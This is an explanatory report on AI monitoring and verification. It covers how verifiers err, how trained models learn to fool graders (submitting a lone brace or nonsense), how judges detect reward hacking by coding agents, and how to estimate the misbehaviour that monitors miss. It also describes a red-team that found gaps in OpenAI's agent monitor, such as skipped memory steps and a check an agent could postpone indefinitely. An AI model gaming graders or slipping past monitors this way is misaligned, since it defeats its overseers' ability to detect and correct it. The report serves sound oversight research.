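Developers often train language models on problems with known answers. A program called a *verifier* compares the model's answer with the reference answer, and the model receives a reward if the verifier accepts its answer. Here the bad cases are wrong answers, and the verifier flags an answer by rejecting it. A false alarm occurs when the verifier rejects a correct answer, and a miss occurs when it accepts a wrong one.

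Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on answers to problems from four data sets. The study treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and they agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, the answer was correct about 99% of the time or more. The simplest of the three rule-based verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On a set of general science questions, all three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

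(Huang and colleagues' precision and recall refer to accepted answers, whereas those in the running example refer to flagged sessions.)

Most of these errors were about the form of the answer. One rule rejected "45°" where the reference answer was π/4, although both describe the same angle. False alarms also became more common as the models giving the answers grew stronger, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have more complicated answers. An operator's rule could similarly raise more false alarms if better agents found more varied but legitimate ways to work.

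### Hybrid verifiers

Huang and colleagues then built a *hybrid verifier*. The rule checks every answer, and a language model rechecks only those the rule rejects, so an answer is rejected only if both reject it. With this verifier, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points.

Unlike the either-flag baseline, the hybrid requires both checks to flag an item. This reduces false alarms but adds the model's misses to the rule's. On the hardest data set, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 1.2% with the rule alone to 4.6% with the hybrid that used the small model chosen for training. This can be a good trade in mathematics, where the rule rarely accepts a wrong answer. It would be a very bad one in the running example, where only 240 of the 1,000 bad sessions set off both checks.

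The hybrid also never rechecks what the rule accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term *silent false positive* for a wrong answer that a verifier accepts. These are rare with mathematics rules but do occur. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, mentions a sequence of rules that accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A hybrid built on those rules would accept every such answer without consulting the model.

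### How much the errors overlap

Huang and colleagues tested each model alone and as part of a hybrid, so we can calculate from their results how often a rule and a model wrongly reject the same correct answer. On the hardest data set, the rule wrongly rejected 12.3% of correct answers.

| Model | Model wrongly rejects | Both wrongly reject | Both, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
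| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.9% | 9.7% | 3.4% |
| xVerify-3B (fine-tuned as a verifier) | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned as a verifier) | 4.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The shared errors are about three to six times as common as they would be if the two checks erred independently, and the correlations range from 0.29 to 0.76. These correlations are between false alarms rather than misses, so they are not values of ρ. They are still a reason not to assume that a rule and a language model will err independently because they work differently. Answers in a very different form from the reference seem to be hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee's account of varying difficulty would predict.

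The overlap may be especially large here because the rule and the model compare the same two short texts, unlike the network-log rule and the monitor.

### When a more accurate verifier is easier to fool

Huang and colleagues used their verifiers to train a language model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 55.0 after training with the rule alone and 57.3 with a hybrid of the rule and an ordinary small model. They then fine-tuned that small model to match GPT-4o's verdicts. Among answers the rule had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

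But the language model trained with this improved verifier scored only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell. It had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of nonsense, which the verifier accepted. Fine-tuning had made the verifier easier to fool with five of the six kinds of trick with detailed results. For example, answers that began with a misleading assurance fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22%.

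Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. xVerify-3B, also fine-tuned, accepted at most 1.1% of the same tricks, and the model trained with it did not learn to exploit it. xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly, whereas the exploited verifier writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer that reasoning, but they compared only a few verifiers, so this explanation is tentative. The experiment does show that higher accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee resistance to tricks missing from that set.

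The monitoring loop should collect cases like the brace, which the rule correctly rejected and the learned verifier accepted. The hybrid followed the learned verifier. An operator who lets a monitor overrule a rule should therefore review some of the sessions where this happens.

### TinyV, a model trained on a rule's rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a model on this kind of disagreement. They collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected and had two larger language models grade them again. Both models marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The verifier's errors were most often due to differences in wording, formatting or notation.

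They used these labels to fine-tune TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To widen the range of examples, they had a language model write more variants of correct answers that the rule might reject, then had models check the labels. The final training set had 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. In use, TinyV checks only the answers that the rule rejects and adds about 6% to training time.

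The procedure has the main steps of the loop, including adjudication. But TinyV learns when to overrule the rule, whereas a monitor in the loop is supposed to learn what it has been missing. In this respect TinyV is more like the triage models that banks use to dismiss false alerts. It never receives wrong answers that the rule accepted, so it cannot learn to catch them.

Training one language model with TinyV instead of the rule alone raised its average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark that the researchers had built from answers that are hard for rules to mark, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 percentage points, though a second model gained 1.6 points on them. These figures may understate the benefit, because a rule-based verifier marked those benchmarks and could have rejected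 correct answers in unusual forms.

The hand check also covered only answers that both larger models had accepted. If both wrongly rejected a correct answer, TinyV learned to reject it too. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, the error that a model in training could exploit.

TinyV's use of written variants could also help an operator whose disagreement set contains few bad sessions. The operator could have a model write variants of the 60 confirmed bad sessions and have a reviewer check them. The variants would not add kinds of misbehaviour that the rule cannot flag, unless the operator asked for those kinds.

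### Which errors are typical of each check

When checking mathematics answers, rules tend to reject too many correct ones, while language models tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on one benchmark in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets that contained only some of the right answers.

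However, Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's tendency to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model. One learned verifier accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Software tests are fixed programs, yet they mostly err by accepting faulty code.

This matters for monitors because the test-file rule works in the opposite way to a mathematics rule. A mathematics rule rejects everything that doesn't match the reference answer, so it rarely misses a wrong one. The test-file rule misses most wrongdoing because it checks for only one kind and passes everything else. Nobody can write a reference answer for honest conduct in general, but an operator can sometimes write one for a narrow part of it, as the network-log rule does with its list of approved addresses.

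| Check | Typical false alarms | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares with a right answer | Correct answers in an unexpected form | Few, mostly from bugs in the rule |
| Rule that looks for a forbidden act | Legitimate reasons for the same act | Any other way of cheating |
| Held-out tests | Slow programs, overlooked edge cases | Shortcuts that also fit the hidden tests |
| Model judge | Honest work that looks unusual | Cheating that depends on context or comes with a plausible excuse |

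Some of the evidence on what AI judges miss comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), which tested models on 517 synthetic sessions with coding agents, 268 of them containing cheating. The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 when it judged sessions one at a time and 0.63 when it could compare several. Newer models may do better, and the researchers had asked for cheating that was hard to spot, so these scores are weak evidence of how well judges do on ordinary sessions.

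When judges detected cheating, they were good at identifying tampering with tests but poor at identifying leaked information or misused tools, which requires understanding the context. Deshpande and colleagues ran no rules, but tampering with tests is also the easiest kind of cheating for a rule to match. This supports the worry that rules mostly catch what a monitor would have caught anyway.

Unlike rules, the judges also often erred by passing a session because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. An operator with little time for review could therefore start with sessions in which an agent did something forbidden and then explained it away.

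## What happens over repeated rounds

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV once on a rule's mistakes, but an operator would normally repeat the monitoring loop on each new batch of sessions. Suppose every batch has the same make-up as the running example, reviewers judge every disagreement correctly, and each retraining teaches the monitor to catch half of the bad sessions that only the rule had caught.

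| Round | Bad sessions in the disagreement set | Reviews needed to find each one | Bad sessions the monitor catches | Bad sessions that either check catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 17 | 800 | 860 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 830 | 860 |
| 3 | 15 | 66 | 845 | 860 |
| Eventually | 0 | – | 860 | 860 |

The two checks together catch 860 bad sessions in every round, even as the monitor improves and the number of confirmed misses falls. The 140 that both miss never enter the set, so the falling number is a misleading measure of success. Each confirmed miss also takes more reviews to find, because misses become rarer while the rule still flags about 970 harmless sessions per batch that the monitor correctly passes.

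### Why an empty disagreement set proves little

The number of confirmed misses can reach zero for several reasons, some much better than others.

| What the monitor has learned | Confirmed misses in the set | False alarms in the set | Bad sessions that neither check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 970 | 140 |
| To flag all test edits, and otherwise judge as before | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| To flag test edits and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 700 |
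| To tell bad test edits from legitimate ones | 0 | 970 | 140 |
| To recognise tampering more widely, including 100 of the shared misses | 0 | 970 | 40 |

An operator who tracks only confirmed misses cannot tell the last four rows apart, so the total size of the set is more informative. A monitor that has learned the concept should keep passing legitimate test edits, so the set should level off at about 970 sessions. If it shrinks towards zero, the monitor is probably copying the rule or flagging too much. An operator who skips review and trains on every flag could easily mistake that shrinkage for the best possible result. The total does not distinguish the last two rows, because they differ only in sessions that the rule never flags.

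A similar loop already exists for chatbots. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of specialised guardrails, which are written policies that a language model applies, with one general guardrail. In 100 conversations, the general guardrail flagged eight that the specialised set missed. The system generated variations of these eight and made five updates to the specialised set, which raised its F1 by seven percentage points from 86%. A few disagreements can be enough for a useful gain, at least on a small data set. But *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lattice cannot discover an attack that the general guardrail also misses, which limits how far it can improve.

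Ming and colleagues found the same limit when they tested *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail that retrains only when a detector flags an input as unusual. Two new kinds of misinformation read like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them and the guardrail never adapted. Its F1 on one of them was 19 out of 100, while Ming and colleagues' own guardrail scored 99 after training on that kind. In their system, staff confirm each new threat before training begins, and reports of harmful content that looks ordinary come mainly from customers.

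### Why learning stops

In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou explain why co-training and related methods stop improving after several rounds. In their version, two classifiers start from the same correctly labelled cases. In every round, each classifier labels some randomly chosen cases for the other. Each is then replaced by the candidate classifier that makes the fewest errors on all the labels received so far.

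They prove that for any small ε there is a round *N* such that, in any later round, each classifier very probably differs from its round-*N* version on at most a fraction ε of cases. The error rates and the rate of disagreement therefore settle as well.

The theorem assumes that each learner's candidate classifiers include a perfect one and are limited in number or flexibility, and that both classifiers start with error rates below one half. The proof also assumes that each growing training set approaches a stable mixture of cases and labels. The final error rate can stay above zero because each classifier trains on the other's mistakes. Wang and Zhou add that the classifiers grow more alike as they label more cases for each other. Once they hardly disagree, each is in effect training on its own labels, and further rounds may make it worse. In experiments on four data sets, disagreement generally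 fell or levelled off after the first few rounds, and error rates seemed to level off when disagreement did.

A fixed rule makes the outcome easier to predict. Another of their theorems shows that when one classifier stays the same and the other retrains on its labels for random cases, their expected disagreement cannot rise. In co-training, disagreement can still grow for a while because both classifiers are learning, as it did in one experiment with very few starting labels. A rule doesn't learn, so if the operator trained the monitor on the rule's verdicts for random sessions, expected disagreement could only fall or stay level. The rule's labels would eventually outnumber the original correct ones, and the monitor would approach whichever candidate best fits the rule. For the test-file rule, that candidate is a copy of the rule, with its 700 misses and 990 false alarms.

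Wang and Zhou also give a condition under which training on another classifier's labels is sure to help, provided that there were enough correct labels at the start. With a fixed rule, it becomes

share of sessions on which the retrained monitor and the rule disagree > rule's error rate + ½ × monitor's original error rate.

In the running example, the rule is wrong on 1.69% of sessions and the monitor on 2.18%, so the guarantee applies only if the two still disagree on more than 2.78% of sessions after retraining. They disagreed on 3.55% at the start, so more than three quarters of the monitor's disagreement with the rule that is training it must remain. The guarantee also concerns total errors, which count a miss and a false alarm equally. By that measure, a monitor that never flagged anything would do better than either check, because it would be wrong on only 1% of sessions.

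The monitoring loop selects sessions by disagreement instead of at random, so these theorems do not strictly cover it. Having reviewers supply the labels also changes where the process ends. The monitor approaches the reviewers' verdicts on the sessions that the rule flags, and learning stops when those sessions provide no new information.

### How the rule loses its value as a check

Before retraining, the rule's confirmed catches can be used to estimate the monitor's recall, because they are a sample of bad sessions that does not depend on what the monitor can detect. The monitor catches 240 of the 300, which correctly gives an estimate of 80%. After the monitor has learned all it can from the rule, it catches all 300 such sessions in a new batch. The estimate is then 100%, but the true recall is 86%.

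The error correlation ρ also rises from zero to 0.26, the highest value that the two checks' miss rates allow, because the rule misses all 140 of the bad sessions that the monitor now misses. This happens even if the monitor has learned to judge test edits perfectly and has copied none of the rule's false alarms. Training removed the misses that the rule could expose, so only those it cannot expose remain. Agreement between the two checks then no longer limits the monitor's error rate, because that bound requires independent errors.

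An operator can preserve some independence by keeping one rule, or some of the data, out of training. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes such a procedure for a guardrail that improves mainly through changes to a written list of user intents. Its developers propose changes using one pool of examples and test them on others. They keep near-duplicates, and variants from the same attack campaign, in the same pool. A stronger model judges unlabeled production conversations without access to the guardrail's decisions. Independent adjudication then covers their disagreements and a sample of their agreements, which may include cases that both missed.

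### When past flags decide where people look

The rule checks every session in every batch, so its own blind spot does not grow. But people may also use past flags to decide which sessions to audit and which rules to write next, which can widen the gap.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this kind of feedback in police patrols. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes already on record there. Any crime the officer discovers adds to that area's record. Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of recorded crimes, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from area A is

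*n*_A λ_A ÷ (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B).

An area with more recorded crimes receives more visits, which produce more records. If the chances of discovery are 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second area. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on luck and the initial records, so nobody can tell from the data that the areas are alike.

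Ensign and colleagues simulated the process with figures from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported brought the split closer to the correct one but didn't fully fix it. Discarding a larger share of discovered crimes from areas that police visited more often did fix it, because this kept frequent visits from inflating an area's record.

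The network-log rule could start a similar process because it catches 294 leaks but only six cases of tampering, although tampering is more common. An operator who divided audit time in proportion to those catches would spend 98% of it on leaks, find more leaks, and have more reason to look for them. Reports from users or engineers who notice misbehaviour themselves could reduce the imbalance, as residents' reports did. Correcting the records works only if someone sometimes looks for each kind of misbehaviour and reviewers recognise it when they see it. Ensign and colleagues assume the equivalent for policing, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

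### Forgetting earlier abilities

Retraining on a narrow set of cases can make a monitor worse at detecting other misbehaviour. The risk is greatest for the 560 bad sessions that only the monitor catches, because the loop cannot detect when the monitor starts missing them. Suppose retraining teaches the monitor to catch all 60 "rule only" sessions but causes it to miss a tenth of those 560. Its recall rises from 80% to 80.4%, and the disagreement set contains no bad sessions. But the two checks together now catch 804 bad sessions instead of 860, so the shared misses rise from 140 to 196.

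An average can hide such losses, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting item by item. It counted questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, adjusting for lucky guesses. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than earlier research on continual learning had suggested. Severe forgetting is therefore not inevitable, but most of these training programmes were broad, unlike repeated retraining on one rule's flags. An operator can check for forgetting in the same way by running each new version of the monitor on stored bad sessions that the old version caught.

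Ming and colleagues retrained a guardrail six times on new threats between April and June 2026. For two of the threats, they tried training on only the new examples that the current version had misjudged or was unsure about. F1 was eight to nine points lower than when they also included some examples it already handled well. For requests about gambling, the guardrail wrongly flagged 8.8% of benign traffic instead of 1.5%. An operator who trained only on the 60 confirmed misses would run a similar risk.

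To fix this, they start each round from the original base model and train it on the data kept from every round so far. F1 on the first new threat was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth. If a version has lost more than five points on any earlier threat, they do not deploy it without further training. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing, although they limit this by discarding many of the examples that are already easy for the guardrail.

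*AdaptiveGuard* reports success from updating one model on ten types of attack in turn, without restarting. The model blocked every test attack when each update ran to the end. However, the paper describes testing each update on the type of attack it had just covered, which is only weak evidence that the model remembered the earlier types.

### When the monitored system changes

Developers often replace the model that an agent runs on, and even an ordinary update can change how often a monitor raises false alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or its threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled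 in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The probes' AUC hardly changed, so testing how well they ranked prompts would not have revealed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase. Monitors that read transcripts may be less sensitive to such updates. Still, any monitor that starts flagging more sessions of every kind will pass fewer of those the rule flags, so the disagreement set will shrink even though the monitor has not improved.

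A more serious change can occur if developers train an agent to avoid flags, or choose the version that sets off the fewest. Suppose this removes 90% of the misbehaviour that either check flags and leaves the rest unchanged. The 860 detectable bad sessions fall to 86, while the 140 that both checks miss remain. The total falls from 1,000 bad sessions to 226, but the checks now catch only 38% of them, down from 86%. The disagreement set contains six bad sessions instead of 60, and an operator could wrongly credit the monitor for that drop. The undetected misbehaviour might also decline if the agent learned to behave better in general, or grow if the agent switched to it from the kinds that training had removed.

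In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn high marks from a grader. Experiments show that this training can shift the model's errors towards the grader's weak points. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect grader of arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, but when the grader consistently accepted a particular kind of wrong answer, the model could learn to exploit this. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

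The grader's initial error rate did not predict the damage. In one comparison, a grader that accepted a smaller range of wrong answers made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse model. A monitor's miss rate could likewise change greatly once developers start training an agent against it, so earlier measurements may soon be out of date.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested graders that mark answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to count as met. With a weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, while with a strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger grader therefore helped a great deal with misbehaviour that the criteria covered.

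The strong grader did not help with qualities the criteria left out. Even after training with it, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed overall quality preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Retraining a monitor on a rule's flags has a similar limit.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm from a grader's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which was more accurate but easier to fool, fits this conclusion. But most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train agents on long tasks against imperfect checks.

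Occasionally using a reliable check can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty grader with the perfect one every tenth step mostly restored learning in runs that had otherwise stalled. Where the faulty grader had caused performance to collapse, they had to use the perfect one every second step. Even then, most models kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

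## How to find and count the cases that both miss

An operator who reviews only flagged sessions will never see a case that both checks miss. The operator can learn how many such cases there are by inferring the number from how much the two checks' catches overlap, or by reading sessions that neither check flagged.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch one batch, mark the fish and release them, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

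The monitor's catches can serve as the first batch and the rule's as the second. After reviewing every flag, the operator has 800 confirmed bad sessions from the monitor and 300 from the rule, with 240 in common. The monitor caught 80% of the rule's 300, so the operator infers that it caught 80% of all bad sessions:

estimated total = 800 × 300 ÷ 240 = 1,000.

The monitor and the rule together found 860 different bad sessions, which leaves 140 that both missed. This is the correct number, whereas the consistency floor gives only a minimum. The review is essential, because the same calculation on raw flags (2,780 from the monitor, 1,290 from the rule and 260 in common) would give about 13,800 bad sessions.

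The method works only if the rule is as likely to catch a bad session that the monitor missed as one that the monitor caught. The table shows how the estimate changes when the error correlation ρ is not zero.

| ρ | Bad sessions both catch | Estimated total | Implied shared misses | Actual shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 203 | 1,182 | 285 | 103 |
| 0 | 240 | 1,000 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 258 | 930 | 88 | 158 |
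| 0.2 | 277 | 866 | 43 | 177 |
| 0.33 (maximum) | 300 | 800 | 0 | 200 |

The estimate falls as the checks share more misses, because they also share more catches, and a large overlap suggests that they have found nearly everything. The usual margin of error does not account for this bias. At ρ = 0.2, the standard formula gives a narrow 95% interval of about 844 to 889, which excludes the true total of 1,000. An operator who suspects a positive correlation should treat the estimate as a minimum.

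The method counts only the bad sessions that the checks had some chance of catching, so it leaves out any that neither check can flag. In the earlier example, there are 20 such sessions, and the method gives a total of 980.

Differences between kinds of misbehaviour bias the estimate only if they affect both checks. The network-log rule that catches 294 of 400 leaks and six of 600 cases of tampering still gives the right total of 1,000 if the monitor catches 80% of each kind. If the monitor instead catches 95% of the leaks and 70% of the tampering, it still catches 800 sessions, but the overlap rises to about 283 and the estimate falls to about 847. The operator can correct for this by estimating each kind separately, but the estimate for tampering then depends on the roughly four sessions that both checks caught. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 840, and an overlap of five would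 give 504.

A third check helps, because the operator can then measure how the catches of each pair overlap and adjust for it. The operator must still make some assumption about the sessions that all three miss. No check should have been used to train another, because once the monitor has learned to catch everything the rule catches, the formula gives 860 × 300 ÷ 300 = 860, an estimate of zero shared misses.

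### Why reviewing only disagreements inflates accuracy

Suppose the operator reviews all 3,550 sessions on which the checks disagree and assumes that the checks are right whenever they agree. The operator would count 880 bad sessions, 620 confirmed by reviewers and 260 flagged by both checks. The monitor flagged 820 of these, so its recall would appear to be 93%, when it is 80%. At ρ = 0.2, its recall would appear to be 97%.

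Medical researchers argued over this problem in the 1990s. New tests that detected the DNA of chlamydia bacteria often came back positive when the older method, growing the bacteria in culture, came back negative. To find out which was right, laboratories ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, a procedure called *discrepant analysis*. The statistician Alula Hadgu objected that this biased the results in favour of the new test. The third test can show that an apparent error by the new test was actually a correct result, but it cannot reveal errors on samples where both tests agreed, because laboratories don't retest those. The bias is worse if the third test works much like the new one and so tends to make the same mistakes.

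Supporters of the procedure correctly replied that culture missed many real infections, so treating it as the truth would have been unfair to better tests. That is a reason to find a better standard for all the samples, or for a random share of them, but the selective retesting is still biased.

Some studies still retest only the samples on which two tests disagree. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* describes a chlamydia test in Fiji. The researchers ran a third test only when this test disagreed with the reference test, and then took the majority result. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further testing of 62 discrepant results, after which the panel's agreement with positive reference results "improved to 95.3%". Some of the panel's apparent misses were counted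 as correct negatives because another test was also negative, and this procedure could only raise the agreement figure or leave it unchanged.

One alternative is to run every test on every sample. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, covers studies that appear to have done this and counted a patient as infected if at least two tests were positive. Another is *latent class analysis*, which treats the true condition as unknown and uses the whole pattern of results to estimate how common it is and how accurate each test is. *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* applied it to 1,809 specimens from 603 patients, ignoring how the discrepant results had been resolved. In its basic form, the method assumes that the tests err independently, as capture-recapture does. It also needs at least three tests, because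 two give only three independent figures and there are five unknowns to estimate (how common the condition is, and two error rates for each test).

### A check on judges that mostly agreed

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether the agent had exploited the shortcut in each of 1,258 runs, and they agreed on 93.6% of the runs.

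People also labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly for their difficulty and especially where the judges had disagreed. In the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear verdict, each judge matched the human label 19 times (76%). Prasad and colleagues call this a "targeted disagreement-audit" and do not treat it as an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. Since they picked hard cases, the judges' accuracy over all the runs may well be higher.

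In the same figures, the two judges agreed on 23 of the 25 cases, but their shared verdict differed from the human label on five of those. Each judge made six errors, so a review restricted to disagreements would have found only one of each judge's six. The sample is too small and too selective to show how often this happens across the other runs, but it shows that judges with 93.6% agreement can still make the same mistakes.

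### How many sessions to audit

A *random audit* avoids the problem by selecting sessions regardless of either check's result. In the running example, neither check flags 96,190 sessions, and 140 of these (about one in 687) are bad. Among the 1,030 sessions that only the rule flagged, about one in 17 is bad. Finding a bad session that both checks missed therefore takes about 40 times as many reviews as finding one that only the rule flagged.

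An operator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that neither check flagged will find 1.5 bad ones on average, and will find none about 23% of the time. A 5% sample (about 4,810 sessions) contains seven on average. If the operator finds exactly seven, the estimate is 7 × 20 = 140 shared misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 288. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't require the checks to err independently. At ρ = 0.2, the same audit would find about nine, giving an interval of about 82 to 342, which excludes the 43 that capture-recapture implies.

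When an audit finds nothing, the operator can still set an upper limit. If a share *p* of the unflagged sessions is bad, the chance that *n* random reviews find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so

95% upper limit on the share of bad sessions ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 reviews that find nothing, the limit is 0.3%, or 289 sessions, about twice the true number. To show that no more than 20 shared misses remain, the operator would need about 14,400 reviews that find nothing.

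All of this assumes that reviewers judge correctly. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of benign sessions would report about 48 false cases in the 5% sample alongside the seven real ones, so every positive finding needs a second review. Missed cases are harder to correct. If reviewers also see nothing wrong with an agent that copies the official fix from a repository's history, the audit will count those sessions as benign.

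### Auditing some sessions more heavily

The operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by *stratifying*: dividing the unflagged sessions into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest suspicion scores contain 100 bad sessions, and the other 86,190 contain 40. The operator reads 500 sessions from each group.

The first group yields five bad sessions on average and the second yields 0.23, so the audit finds about 5.2 instead of 1.5. To estimate the total, the operator counts each bad session from the first group 20 times and each from the second group 172 times, because each reviewed session represents that many sessions in its group. The standard error falls from about 116 to 94. Stratifying therefore greatly helps the operator find training examples but only modestly improves the count.

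Grouping sessions by the monitor's scores can also make the estimate less precise, because the scores come from the monitor that missed these sessions. If all 140 missed sessions were in the low-score group, the same audit would find 0.8 of them on average, and the standard error would rise to about 155. An operator could instead group sessions by something the monitor's judgement doesn't affect, such as whether the agent had access to passwords or could change a live system. Every group must still have some chance of review, or the labels will be selective in the same way as the rule's labels.

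### OpenAI's layered system

At least one large monitoring system, which OpenAI described in October 2026, already uses random sampling. Its first layer is a set of probes that read the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people. The probes reduce the reviewer's workload, but OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag.

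Random sampling lets the company estimate how much the probes miss, by multiplying the reviewer's confirmed finds in the sample by 20. But if the reviewer recognised 80% of bad sessions, any one that the probes had passed would have only a 4% chance of being caught. The same kind of misbehaviour would have to occur about 74 times before the system had a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and more often still if the reviewer tended to miss that kind. Random sampling is therefore much better suited to finding recurring misbehaviour than a rare act of sabotage.

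The sample also measures the probes against another model, so people will find the cases that this reviewer wrongly passes only if they read some of what it passed. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system, along with simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

Every estimate so far covers only the sessions in the operator's records. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that focused on what share of agents' activity the company monitored and whether agents could evade the monitor. The exercise covered the monitoring system as of July 21, before OpenAI expanded it.

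Evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of the traffic from internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. "Eligible" means only that the traffic was supposed to reach a monitor, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The 75% to 94% estimate leaves out agents on an internal research service whose size the evaluators could not establish.

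OpenAI's monitor skipped the steps in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work, which probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have put off the check indefinitely by continuing to act (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). The evaluators could not find out whether any agent had done so. OpenAI had noticed the memory problem before the evaluation and fixed it while the evaluation was under way. It says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not tested those fixes.

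A gap of this size matters as much as a large drop in the monitor's accuracy. If 10% of sessions in the running example reached neither check, and misbehaviour was as common there as elsewhere, the monitor would catch 720 bad sessions instead of 800. The rule would catch 270 and the overlap would be 216, so capture-recapture would estimate a total of 900. That estimate would leave out the 100 bad sessions in the unmonitored traffic, and a random audit of the monitor's records would miss them too. The operator needs a separate list of everything the agents did, such as billing or server records, to compare with what the monitor received.

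### When employees' reports are the test

Companies can also test a monitor on misbehaviour that people found without it. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI argues that this "tells us little" if employees notice only obvious cases.

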